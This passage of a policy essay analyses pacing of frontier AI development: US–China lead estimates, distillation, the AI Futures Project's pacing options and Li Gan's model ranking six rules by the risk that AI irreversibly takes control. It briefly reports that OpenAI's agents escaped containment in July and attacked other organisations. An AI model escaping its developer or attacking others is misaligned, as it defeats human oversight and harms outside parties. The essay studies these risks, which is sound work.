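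Rivals kept releasing models throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. These launches are little evidence of displacement, because companies decide to train a model long before they release it, and the launches would almost certainly have happened even if OpenAI had never paused.

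Evidence of displacement would have to come from things that can change within weeks, such as where customers spend their money, which offers researchers accept and who rents spare chips. Anthropic would be a poor comparison because it was cutting back some of its own work that summer for similar reasons. The August pause also left little to displace, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

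Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested it was impossible for any one company to slow down without regulators. OpenAI's two slowdowns count against that claim, since neither was ordered. But the August pause lasted only weeks, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because an AI company whose agents attack other organisations can expect lawsuits and investigations. We can therefore learn little from the pause about whether a company would give up its position for years to protect everyone else.

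The danger in these cases also came from the companies' own training and testing. If OpenAI halts a run because it can't contain the agents, it removes the chance that those agents will escape. A rival that gains some of OpenAI's customers recreates that danger only if it starts extra runs and contains them equally badly. In terms of the three-company example, *d* is probably small for a pause of a few weeks. It would grow if the September pause lasted long enough for OpenAI's models to fall behind, because customers and staff would then have a reason to leave.

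## A slowdown in the United States while China continues

American officials make much the same argument about China that AI companies make about one another. In mid-September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium on AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relayed both remarks from Reuters in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. President Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*.

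Johnson expects the United States to stay ahead without a moratorium and to fall behind with one. His conclusion depends on a fixed forecast of the rival, in which Chinese laboratories progress about as fast with the moratorium as without it. In a responsive forecast, the rival's pace depends on the leader's. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat towing them but never overtakes it.

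The two forecasts give different catch-up times. Nearly all published estimates of the American lead are what scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time, by contrast, has to be forecast. On a fixed forecast it equals the lead, so with a seven-month lead the United States could halt for at most seven months before China caught up.

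### What a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The best-known form is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

Distillation saves the follower a great deal of computing power. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, which involve many failed attempts. A follower can train on the finished solutions and skip most of those attempts. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples written by the company's own strongest model.

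Chinese companies are also distilling American models on a growing scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months.

Followers can also save by buying training data and practice environments a few months late, when the price has dropped, and by reading about techniques that others have already shown to work. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. The leader also shows followers what is worth attempting. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that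 DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects to the claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. This is a good reply to the view that China can't innovate, but a responsive forecast requires only that Chinese laboratories would be noticeably further behind if they had nobody to follow.

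### Estimating China's dependence

ChinaTalk estimates how much further behind Chinese developers would be. It starts from an average gap of about seven months, which Epoch AI measured by comparing the scores of Chinese and American models on its capability index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, partly because companies release models at irregular intervals.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst therefore personally estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than the one based on release dates.

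The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from added computing power, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.

IFP attributes the loss of 6.5 months, about half of the original 13-month lead, to distillation. It calibrated this figure on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's published experiments. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven that Epoch AI measured. This match is encouraging, but it could also result from errors in the two estimates cancelling out. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of it, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could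 not follow the United States.

The least certain step is converting computing power into time. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's estimate makes each doubling worth a little over three months. On that scale, 6.5 months equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If that is right, a sixteenfold advantage should be worth 14 to 29 months, and something besides distillation must be helping China keep up.

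IFP used different figures in a report of August 2026, putting the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. It said stopping distillation could lengthen the lead by roughly seven months, "per a US industry estimate". American AI companies want the government to act against distillation, so they have an interest in a high figure. These numbers imply that a tenfold advantage would give a 15-month lead without distillation, whereas the other estimate has a 13-month lead from a sixteenfold advantage. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks that the gap could almost double without distillation. The present gap is three to six months according to the Hindustan Times article, so on his estimate stopping distillation could add somewhat less than three to six months.

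All these estimates suggest that the dependence is substantial, between about three and seven months. None is based on observing how Chinese laboratories respond when American progress slows, because that progress hasn't slowed for long enough.

### How long a slowdown could last

How soon China would overtake a slowed United States depends on the choice of forecast. In a simple calculation, progress is measured in months at the present American rate, and the United States starts seven months ahead. On the fixed forecast, China gains a month of progress every month. On the responsive forecast, Chinese laboratories can follow closely behind the Americans but can pass them only by their own efforts, which alone would have left them 13.5 months behind at the start. The time until China overtakes is the gap, seven months on the fixed forecast or 13.5 on the responsive one, divided by the share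 of American speed given up.

| American pace | China overtakes (fixed forecast) | China overtakes (responsive forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of full speed | 28 months | 54 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 27 months |
| Complete halt | 7 months | 13.5 months |

The responsive forecast nearly doubles the time available, but Americans who halted for two years would lose the lead on either forecast. They would lose most of their margin well before that, because Chinese laboratories could keep distilling the models that existed when the halt began. But AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his laboratory from distilling other companies' models, reasoning that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance get ahead.

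The calculation assumes that China's own efforts stay the same. An American slowdown might encourage Beijing to spend more, since China would have a better chance of taking the lead, or it might send investors and researchers to Chinese companies. The conversion into months also relies on past trends. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a laboratory with slightly better models may widen its lead much faster than before, and a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today.

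### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

A government could slow companies down by limiting what they put into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects such limits to take away a sizable part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last one, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses much less than half its progress. By IFP's conversion, halving computing power sets a company back about three months, and cutting it by three quarters sets it back 6.5 months. The larger cut would use up nearly all of the seven-month lead if China's pace stayed the same, but more of it would remain if Chinese laboratories slowed down because they had less to copy.

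Under delayed release, companies keep training at full speed but test each model for longer before the public can use it. If they add six months of testing, Chinese laboratories have to wait six months longer for new models to distil. The gap between released models would shrink, but the gap between the best models each side had built might stay the same or grow.

The delay therefore protects the lead, but it slows only public access. The right baseline is the same model released earlier, and the benefit is any harm the extra testing prevents outside the company. The delay does not stop an unreleased model from escaping its developer, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or from helping to build a more dangerous successor. IFP also fears that power could become concentrated if companies use much stronger models internally than anyone else can buy, and a longer delay widens that gap.

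### Four ways to pace American companies

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, then described four options that the government could impose domestically.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They would keep their revenue but have no computing power left to train frontier models. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap, partly because companies could stockpile training data before the pause began.

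Its second option is a looser division of computing power, for example at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the shares. Because the auditors could hardly distinguish safety research from research that also makes models stronger, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be paying for discoveries that its competitors could use for free.

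Only 5% of computing power would remain for making models more capable. A company that now spends half its computing power on this would be left with a tenth of its former amount, which is a delay of about 11 months by IFP's conversion. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would contribute as much to capability as another 5%, which shortens the delay to between seven and eight months. That is still longer than the entire lead under a fixed forecast, so the option makes sense only if China would slow down too or if the government relaxed the shares in time. The group wants officials to adjust the shares as they measure progress.

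The third option bars companies from using an AI system in their own research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would slow development most if AI research were close to automating itself, and would otherwise have little effect. It would also give outsiders time with a model before its developer used it to build the next one. But with China seven to nine months behind, Chinese researchers could by then have AI assistants about as good as those American researchers were allowed to use.

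In the last option, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work in advance, and the government would set a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would have a reason to choose safer designs even when they cost more, and could speed up whenever they had good evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best rule if governments carried it out well. But it would be the easiest to abuse, because companies would lobby the assessors and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

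The group recommends starting with the simplest option and then moving to the harder ones, but using either the second or the third, not both. It is confident that strict pacing should begin by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now.

### Checking the risk figures

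The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the difference to distillation and to China's use of algorithms that Americans discovered. For a complete halt, the fixed forecast gave seven months and the responsive forecast gave 13.5, so the estimate of about a year is closer to the responsive forecast.

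The group also gives an example of how much that time might reduce the risk. It supposes that going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take a year and a half, with a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. The group's fourth option might lower that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group calculates that this reduction, spread over three companies, is roughly 1% per company per month.

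Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and limiting the risk to 0.94% in each keeps the total at 40%. But 18 months is how long the transition takes at full speed, and pacing is meant to lengthen it. If pacing added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and the limit would have to be about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%.

| Monthly limit per company | Duration | Total risk from three companies |
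|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 months | 42% |
| 1% | 30 months | 60% |
| 0.57% | 30 months | 40% |
| 1% | 46 months | 75% |

A 1% monthly limit kept in force for almost four years would allow as much total risk as the group expects at full speed. This is another case of state risk, so a regulator that caps risk by the month also has to decide how many months to allow, or lower the cap as the transition lengthens. The group does say that the monthly limit should vary, with less risk allowed early in the transition than late. Its conversion also assigns the entire 40% to three companies and none to Chinese developers.

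The 40% risk under pacing applies only if the United States keeps its lead. If the risk were 90% once China overtook, compared with 75% at full speed, pacing would still be safer unless the chance of being overtaken was above 70%. The threshold is much lower for an official who thinks AI takeover is unlikely. If full speed carried a 5% risk, pacing reduced it to 3%, and losing the lead was as bad as 20 extra percentage points of risk, pacing would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead was below 10%. So a responsive forecast may not persuade someone who sees little danger in going fast, while someone who accepts the 75% figure could support pacing even on a fairly pessimistic forecast of China.

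### Slowing down within the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his own version in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Kumari reports that he wants companies to have enough time to improve their safeguards, and outside evaluators based inside the companies to have enough time to check them, without a halt to training. AI companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and global coordination would come last.

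Amodei accepts the fixed forecast. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first, through tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

Adding the benefits of that crackdown to those of a responsive forecast would count the same 6.5 months twice, because both come from China having no American models to copy. If the United States stopped distillation before slowing down, its lead might grow from seven months to 13.5. Chinese laboratories would then be relying on their own efforts, so an American slowdown would not slow them further, and China would again take 13.5 months to overtake after a complete halt. Stopping distillation early would still give the United States a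 larger lead in the meantime.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Many of them also worry about Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but can't use it for AI without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If a plan to get ahead first and slow down later doesn't specify how many months of lead are enough, the slowdown may never happen.

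In IFP's version of pacing, the government would instead set a danger threshold in advance by specifying which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous. It would encourage companies that crossed the threshold to move staff and computing power into safety research, protection against attacks, or wider use of existing models. IFP isn't asking for a slowdown now. For now, it wants measures that have few downsides if the danger proves small, don't put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, and are hard to misuse.

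IFP's no-action forecast also differs from that of Johnson, who compares a moratorium with continued American progress. IFP thinks that if serious harm occurred and the government had prepared nothing, the public might demand a cruder response, such as the ban on new data centres that some politicians have already proposed. A prepared slowdown could leave the United States further ahead of China than such a response would.

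### The reaction in China

The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI development to be safe. China's public reaction in September gave little sign of this. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered questions about the proposed slowdown by calling for open and inclusive development and warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Experts told the Global Times that both the American officials and the AI executives wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

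A state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do, and a government has little reason to promise that it will copy a rival's restraint. Ma's suspicion would be harder to maintain if American companies visibly stopped training. But Amodei gives Chinese readers some grounds for that suspicion by asking for tighter chip controls in the same essay as his proposal. Those controls lengthen the American lead and may make a Chinese slowdown less likely. In September China was already threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

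### Theft, chips and speeding up again

A seven-month lead is worth little if China can steal the leading model. IFP says well-resourced states can already steal model weights and AI companies can't prevent it. The risk of theft weakens the case for full speed at least as much as the case for pacing, because a race to build a much stronger model could give China that model almost immediately. The realistic comparison is between two American leads that may both be short. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing capability while hurrying to improve security might even leave the country with a larger lead when it matters most. That requires companies to use the time to improve security, and theft during the slowdown would still give China everything built so far.

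Chinese chip production could make China less dependent on the United States. The AI Futures Project earlier forecast that this would not happen fast enough to matter by 2027, because Chinese factories lack the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, has made. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei could fit Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, according to 80,000 Hours.

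For now, China's access to American chips undermines a US slowdown more than its domestic chip production does. IFP estimates that the United States makes 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China but has only about ten times as much to use, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese computing power by the end of next year. A pacing rule that left chips idle could increase that access, since chipmakers would look for other customers. The AI Futures Project's first two options largely avoid this by letting AI companies keep using their chips to serve customers. China's domestic production matters more the longer a slowdown lasts, so it is a stronger objection to a ten-year pause than to a one-year pause.

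The AI Futures Project assumes that the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. That may be hard, because officials would have to notice China catching up, agree to lift a rule that voters might have come to support, and wait while companies trained a new model. If noticing and deciding took three months and training took five, the process would have to start eight months before China drew level, which is longer than the whole measured lead. The delay would be shorter under a rule that let some frontier research continue. A law could also set in advance the conditions for lifting the limits, so that officials wouldn't need a new vote, but companies would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

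### What would settle the dispute

The best test is already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, mainly by making it harder to extract the reasoning their models produce before answering. Anthropic says the new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered such reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

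If distillation shortens the gap by 6.5 months and the defences hold, the gap should grow from about seven months towards 13. If it stays at seven, Chinese laboratories probably depend on American models less than IFP thinks, and the fixed forecast looks better. The full increase would take at least 6.5 months to appear, because a backward-looking gap can't grow by more than one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops completely.

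If the gap did not grow, distillers could also have found a way around the measures against distillation. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers of access to Claude also sell their customers' conversations. Researchers would therefore need to track the gap, how much data Chinese companies still obtain, and how many chips they can use.

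Comparing subjects would help to separate these explanations. Hiding a model's reasoning matters most in subjects such as mathematics, where the final answer may be a single number. In programming, a customer can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so distillers lose less. If the defences explain China's slowdown, its models should fall behind more in mathematics than in programming. A shortage of chips would probably hold back both.

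Measuring two other quantities requires evidence from inside companies. One is how far unreleased American models are ahead of released ones, which the evaluators in Amodei's proposal could measure. The other is how long a company needs to resume frontier training after a halt. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 should already have produced some data on this, and a government could require companies to report such data before it relies on a plan to speed up again.

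## Six ways to slow a frontier laboratory, compared in one model

The AI Futures Project's four options for pacing American companies work so differently that they are hard to rank by argument alone. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put these options and two variants into one mathematical model. Gan compared each of the six rules with the same no-action forecast, in which a frontier laboratory runs at full speed. Most of the key numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the results depend on that group's judgements.

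### Compute, knowledge and danger

The model covers the AI Futures Project's 18-month full-speed run from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Over that period, capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1, and the laboratory's compute, *K*, doubles every six months. The laboratory gives a share *x* of its compute to capability research, a share *s* to safety research, and the rest to customers. At full speed, these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

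Monthly gain in capability = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Because of the square root, a laboratory has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. The factor φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period, since stronger models are better at AI research. Progress therefore starts slowly and accelerates, and the laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

Monthly gain in safety knowledge = 0.086 × *a* × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05))

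Here *a* is the productivity of safety research, which is 1 in the main scenario. Half of the usual learning comes from studying models the laboratory has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety research. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies that share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

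Monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × monthly gain in capability) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

The hazard is the rate at which an irreversible loss of human control occurs, given that it has not already occurred. State risk, *h*, and step risk, *k*, both depend on the capability level. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both risks in the same proportion. At the usual safety share, each month of research cuts the hazard at all later times by 8.3%, so about eight months halve it.

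### Turning a monthly hazard into a probability

If monthly hazards add up to a total of *H*, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11% rather than 12%. A 75% risk leaves a 25% chance of getting through safely, so *H* must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Halving the hazard at every moment would halve *H* to 0.693, which would lower the risk to 50% rather than 37.5%.

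At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If the final rate lasted a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70%. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

### Six rules and what they achieve

Gan set five of the rules so that each delays at least one stage of development by about 12 months, and no stage by more. Twelve months is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up. The sixth rule, which reserves a minimum share for safety research and takes it from customers, causes no delay. These settings make the rules comparable, but they are not the best possible version of each rule.

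| Rule | What the laboratory does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Keeps its usual shares | 75% |
| Minimum shares | Gives 25% of compute to safety research, about 67% to customers and 7.7% to capability research | 16% |
| Pause, with safety research | Stops capability research for 12 months and moves its compute to safety research | 20% |
| Safety minimum | Moves compute from customers to safety research | 46% |
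| Pause, serving customers | Stops all research for 12 months and gives customers all the compute | 63% |
| Monthly ceiling | Slows down whenever the hazard would exceed 0.0492 a month | 65% |
| Older models in research | Does capability research with the models of 21 months earlier | 68% |

The two pauses last equally long and give up the same amount of time relative to China, yet one leaves three times as much risk as the other. During the pause that serves customers, the laboratory learns at half its usual rate, and a year removes about 40% of later danger. During the pause with safety research, the safety share rises to 55%, the laboratory learns at 2.16 times its usual rate, and a year removes about 89%. Gan gave each pause its best starting date, so bad timing does not explain the gap. Whether a 12-month pause is worthwhile therefore depends on what the laboratory would do with its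 chips.

The AI Futures Project would like to include safety research in its pause, but proposes the version that serves customers because safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. Overcoming that difficulty seems worth a lot of effort, because even when Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, the pause with safety research leaves a 26% risk, compared with 63% for the pause that is easy to check.

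The ceiling does badly because the simulated laboratory runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, then stays there for almost 17 months. Those months alone add up to a hazard of about 0.83, or a 56% risk. A laboratory that had built up safety knowledge earlier could have complied with the same ceiling at much less risk.

Early delay adds little hazard in this model because the first AI systems are fairly safe. At the start, an extra month at the usual safety share adds about 0.002 to the total hazard through longer exposure and removes about 0.119 by making later development safer. The benefit shrinks as the laboratory advances, because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current system becomes more dangerous to keep running. After about month 16, an extra month adds more hazard than it removes.

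### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A government that adopts pacing may want to promise both that monthly danger will stay below some level and that China won't catch up. Gan calculates how productive safety research has to be for any rule to achieve both.

If nobody did any safety research, the model at the end of the period would carry a state risk of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. This risk is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492, so safety knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 × 2.74, or about 0.236 a month, and each halving takes 2.9 months. The laboratory therefore needs at least 17.2 months of safety research (the intermediate figures are rounded).

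Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the limit is 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the minimum would rise from 17.2 to 34.4 months and no rule could meet the deadline. Meeting it requires safety research to be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30).

Even that may not be enough, because the calculation puts all compute into safety research for the entire 30 months, with none left for building the models. It also leaves out step risk. Doubling the ceiling would help somewhat by removing one halving, which lowers the minimum to 14.3 months and the required productivity to about 0.48.

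### Starting a year late with an eighth of the compute

Gan also describes a plan that lets the laboratory keep both promises at a productivity not far above the minimum. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original full-speed development schedule, reaching every stage exactly a year late.

The repeat takes a much smaller share of compute because the laboratory's stock has grown in the meantime. Suppose the laboratory starts with 100 units of compute and, at full speed, would give 50 of them to capability research. A year later it has 400 units, and 50 is only one eighth of that. The stock and the amount needed for the repeat then both double every six months, so one eighth remains enough and the other seven eighths can go to safety research.

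This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. That threshold is above the theoretical minimum of 0.57 mainly because step risk returns when development resumes, which doubles the hazard and requires one more halving. Spending an eighth of compute on capability research also slows learning slightly. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't offer a plan that works or show that none exists.

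Gan compares an 8% risk of catastrophe under the plan with 75% at full speed, but the two figures assume different levels of productivity. The 8% assumes a productivity of 0.69, while the 75% comes from the main scenario. If research were only 0.69 times as productive and the AI models just as dangerous, full speed would carry a risk of about 88%, according to the model's equations. At the main scenario's productivity, the plan leaves a 2% risk. The like-for-like comparisons are therefore 8% against 88% and 2% against 75%, and both make the plan look better than Gan's comparison does.

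The ceiling in the table allowed a 65% risk at that productivity. The 2% plan meets the same ceiling and deadline, but under it the laboratory learns before it builds anything more dangerous.

Under the plan, customers get no services for the first 30 months, so they lose all of the value of those services over two years but only 13% over five years. The five-year loss is smaller because compute and model quality keep growing, so most of the five-year value comes late.

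A company with no customers for two and a half years would also have trouble paying for computing power that doubles every six months, as Gan assumes it does under every rule. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with a smaller loss of services is possible. The laboratory learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. This reduces services by 4.1% over five years and by about half over two years, and it leaves a risk of 8%. A company could more plausibly survive this version, but it has no margin if research proves less productive than expected.

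### One group's judgements

The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example", including the 75% risk at full speed and the 40% risk under its risk ceiling. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan estimated it from these two guesses. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, then calculated how much researchers would have to learn in that year.

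The productivity figure is therefore one group's guess about one policy, reinterpreted as a guess about another. If the group had said 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would have made safety research only about 0.4 times as productive. The ceiling and deadline require at least 0.57, so it would be impossible to meet both. The model also isn't independent evidence that early pauses work, since Gan chose the productivity figure that makes an early pause work.

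Gan cites other forecasters who expect much less danger. One group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%. When Gan reruns the model with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% and tightens the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity stays at 0.57 and 0.69. A regulator who put the risk at 25% but kept the original ceiling would need a productivity of only about 0.35 to pass the first test. But people who expect less danger also have less to gain from giving up the same services.

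The length of the period is also uncertain. If it lasted 36 months at full speed, the plan to learn for a year first would work at a slightly lower productivity, 0.59, but would reduce five-year services by 43%, because customers would wait 48 months.

The assumed division of compute is also only roughly right. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% in the model. The division affects where compute for safety research should come from. In the baseline, it is better to take it from customers if they can use the compute that capability research frees at the end. Once capability research takes more than 64% of the total, it is better to take it from that research. Anthropic's accounts put at least 73% of the spending outside paying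 customers, but this includes free users and internal work, so they don't show whether capability research exceeds 64%.

### The rival as a deadline

China appears in the model only as the 12-month limit on delay. It does not speed up when the United States slows down, and Chinese AI systems add no danger. The 8% therefore covers only the risk from American frontier AI, and it depends on the further assumption that danger ends once the laboratory has built an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control.

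The deadline depends on whether the forecast of China is fixed or responsive. If China could catch up in seven months, the deadline would be 25 months instead of 30, and the minimum research productivity for the same ceiling would rise from 0.57 to 0.69. If an agreement with China allowed two years of delay, the minimum would fall to 0.41. A longer estimated catch-up time can therefore offset a lower estimate of research productivity, and vice versa, but someone who is pessimistic about both has to accept a looser ceiling.

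The safety minimum avoids this dispute, because capability research continues as before and every stage arrives on time. The companion paper on compute describes better versions of it. In one, the laboratory gives about 26% of compute to safety research early in the period and then returns to 5%. This lowers the risk from 75% to 52%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. A more finely adjusted version lowers the risk to 51%, or to 14% if the full-speed risk is 25%. An official who fears that any delay would hand China the lead could still support such a rule, so for that official it is a more relevant alternative to full speed than a pause.

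The model also assumes full speed without a restriction, although that pace depends on how laboratories react to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pace as the outcome of a race in which each laboratory gains by arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. The no-action forecast therefore stays close to full speed even with the accord in force.

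### When safety research is less productive

Gan repeated the comparison of the six rules assuming less productive safety research, each time rescaling the danger so that full speed still carried a 75% risk. When productivity was half or a quarter of the original assumption, Gan also adjusted the rules to keep the delay within a year. Gan left the rules at their original settings for the case with no learning at all.

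| Rule | As assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 16% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Pause, with safety research | 20% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| Safety minimum | 46% | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| Pause, serving customers | 63% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| Monthly ceiling | 65% | 96% | over 99% | – |
| Older models in research | 68% | 81% | 87% | 92% |

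Minimum shares rank first in the main scenario but are worse than full speed if safety research achieves nothing. They slow the laboratory at every level of capability, which adds state risk, and without learning nothing offsets that risk. Requiring older models in research does even more harm, because most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

The pauses reduce risk a little even when nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits, so the laboratory later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. Critics of pauses fear this compute overhang, but in this model it reduces risk. The result depends on Gan's assumption that a given advance in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. If sudden advances are more dangerous than gradual ones, the benefit could disappear. Timing also matters, since a 12-month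 pause that began in month 15 would raise the risk by about eight points.

Whether the ceiling raises or lowers risk depends on the baseline. Suppose safety research is half as productive as assumed and the regulator keeps the original ceiling. If full speed still carries a 75% risk, the ceiling raises the risk to 82%. But if the models are as dangerous as in the main scenario, weaker research raises the risk at full speed to 94%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%. The first baseline suits someone confident of the 75% but unsure about safety research, while the second suits someone confident about how dangerous the models would be without safety research. Either way the deadline fails, because complying with the ceiling delays development by 25 months in one case and 33 in the other.

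Rules that fix how a laboratory uses its compute delay development by a predictable amount, but the level of danger under them depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. With a ceiling on monthly danger, the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the original ceiling would delay development by 52 months, and a government worried about China would probably have abandoned the ceiling by then.

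The ranking also depends on when safety research is most productive. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, because stronger AI systems could then help with safety research. It criticizes fixed shares of compute for adding most of the extra time while capability is still low. In Gan's main scenario, extra time is more valuable early, because researchers learn as much in a month at the start as in a month at the end, and none of what they learn becomes outdated.

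If the productivity of safety research instead triples over the period, the risk is 10% under the ceiling, 12% under minimum shares and 20% under the pause with safety research. If safety research also benefits from growing computing power as capability research does, the risk under the ceiling falls to about 1%. The AI Futures Project's preference for a risk ceiling is therefore consistent with the model only under more optimistic assumptions about late safety research than those in Gan's main scenario.

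The best starting date for a pause is less sensitive. Tripling productivity alone leaves it at the start of the period. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best start moves to about month nine, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

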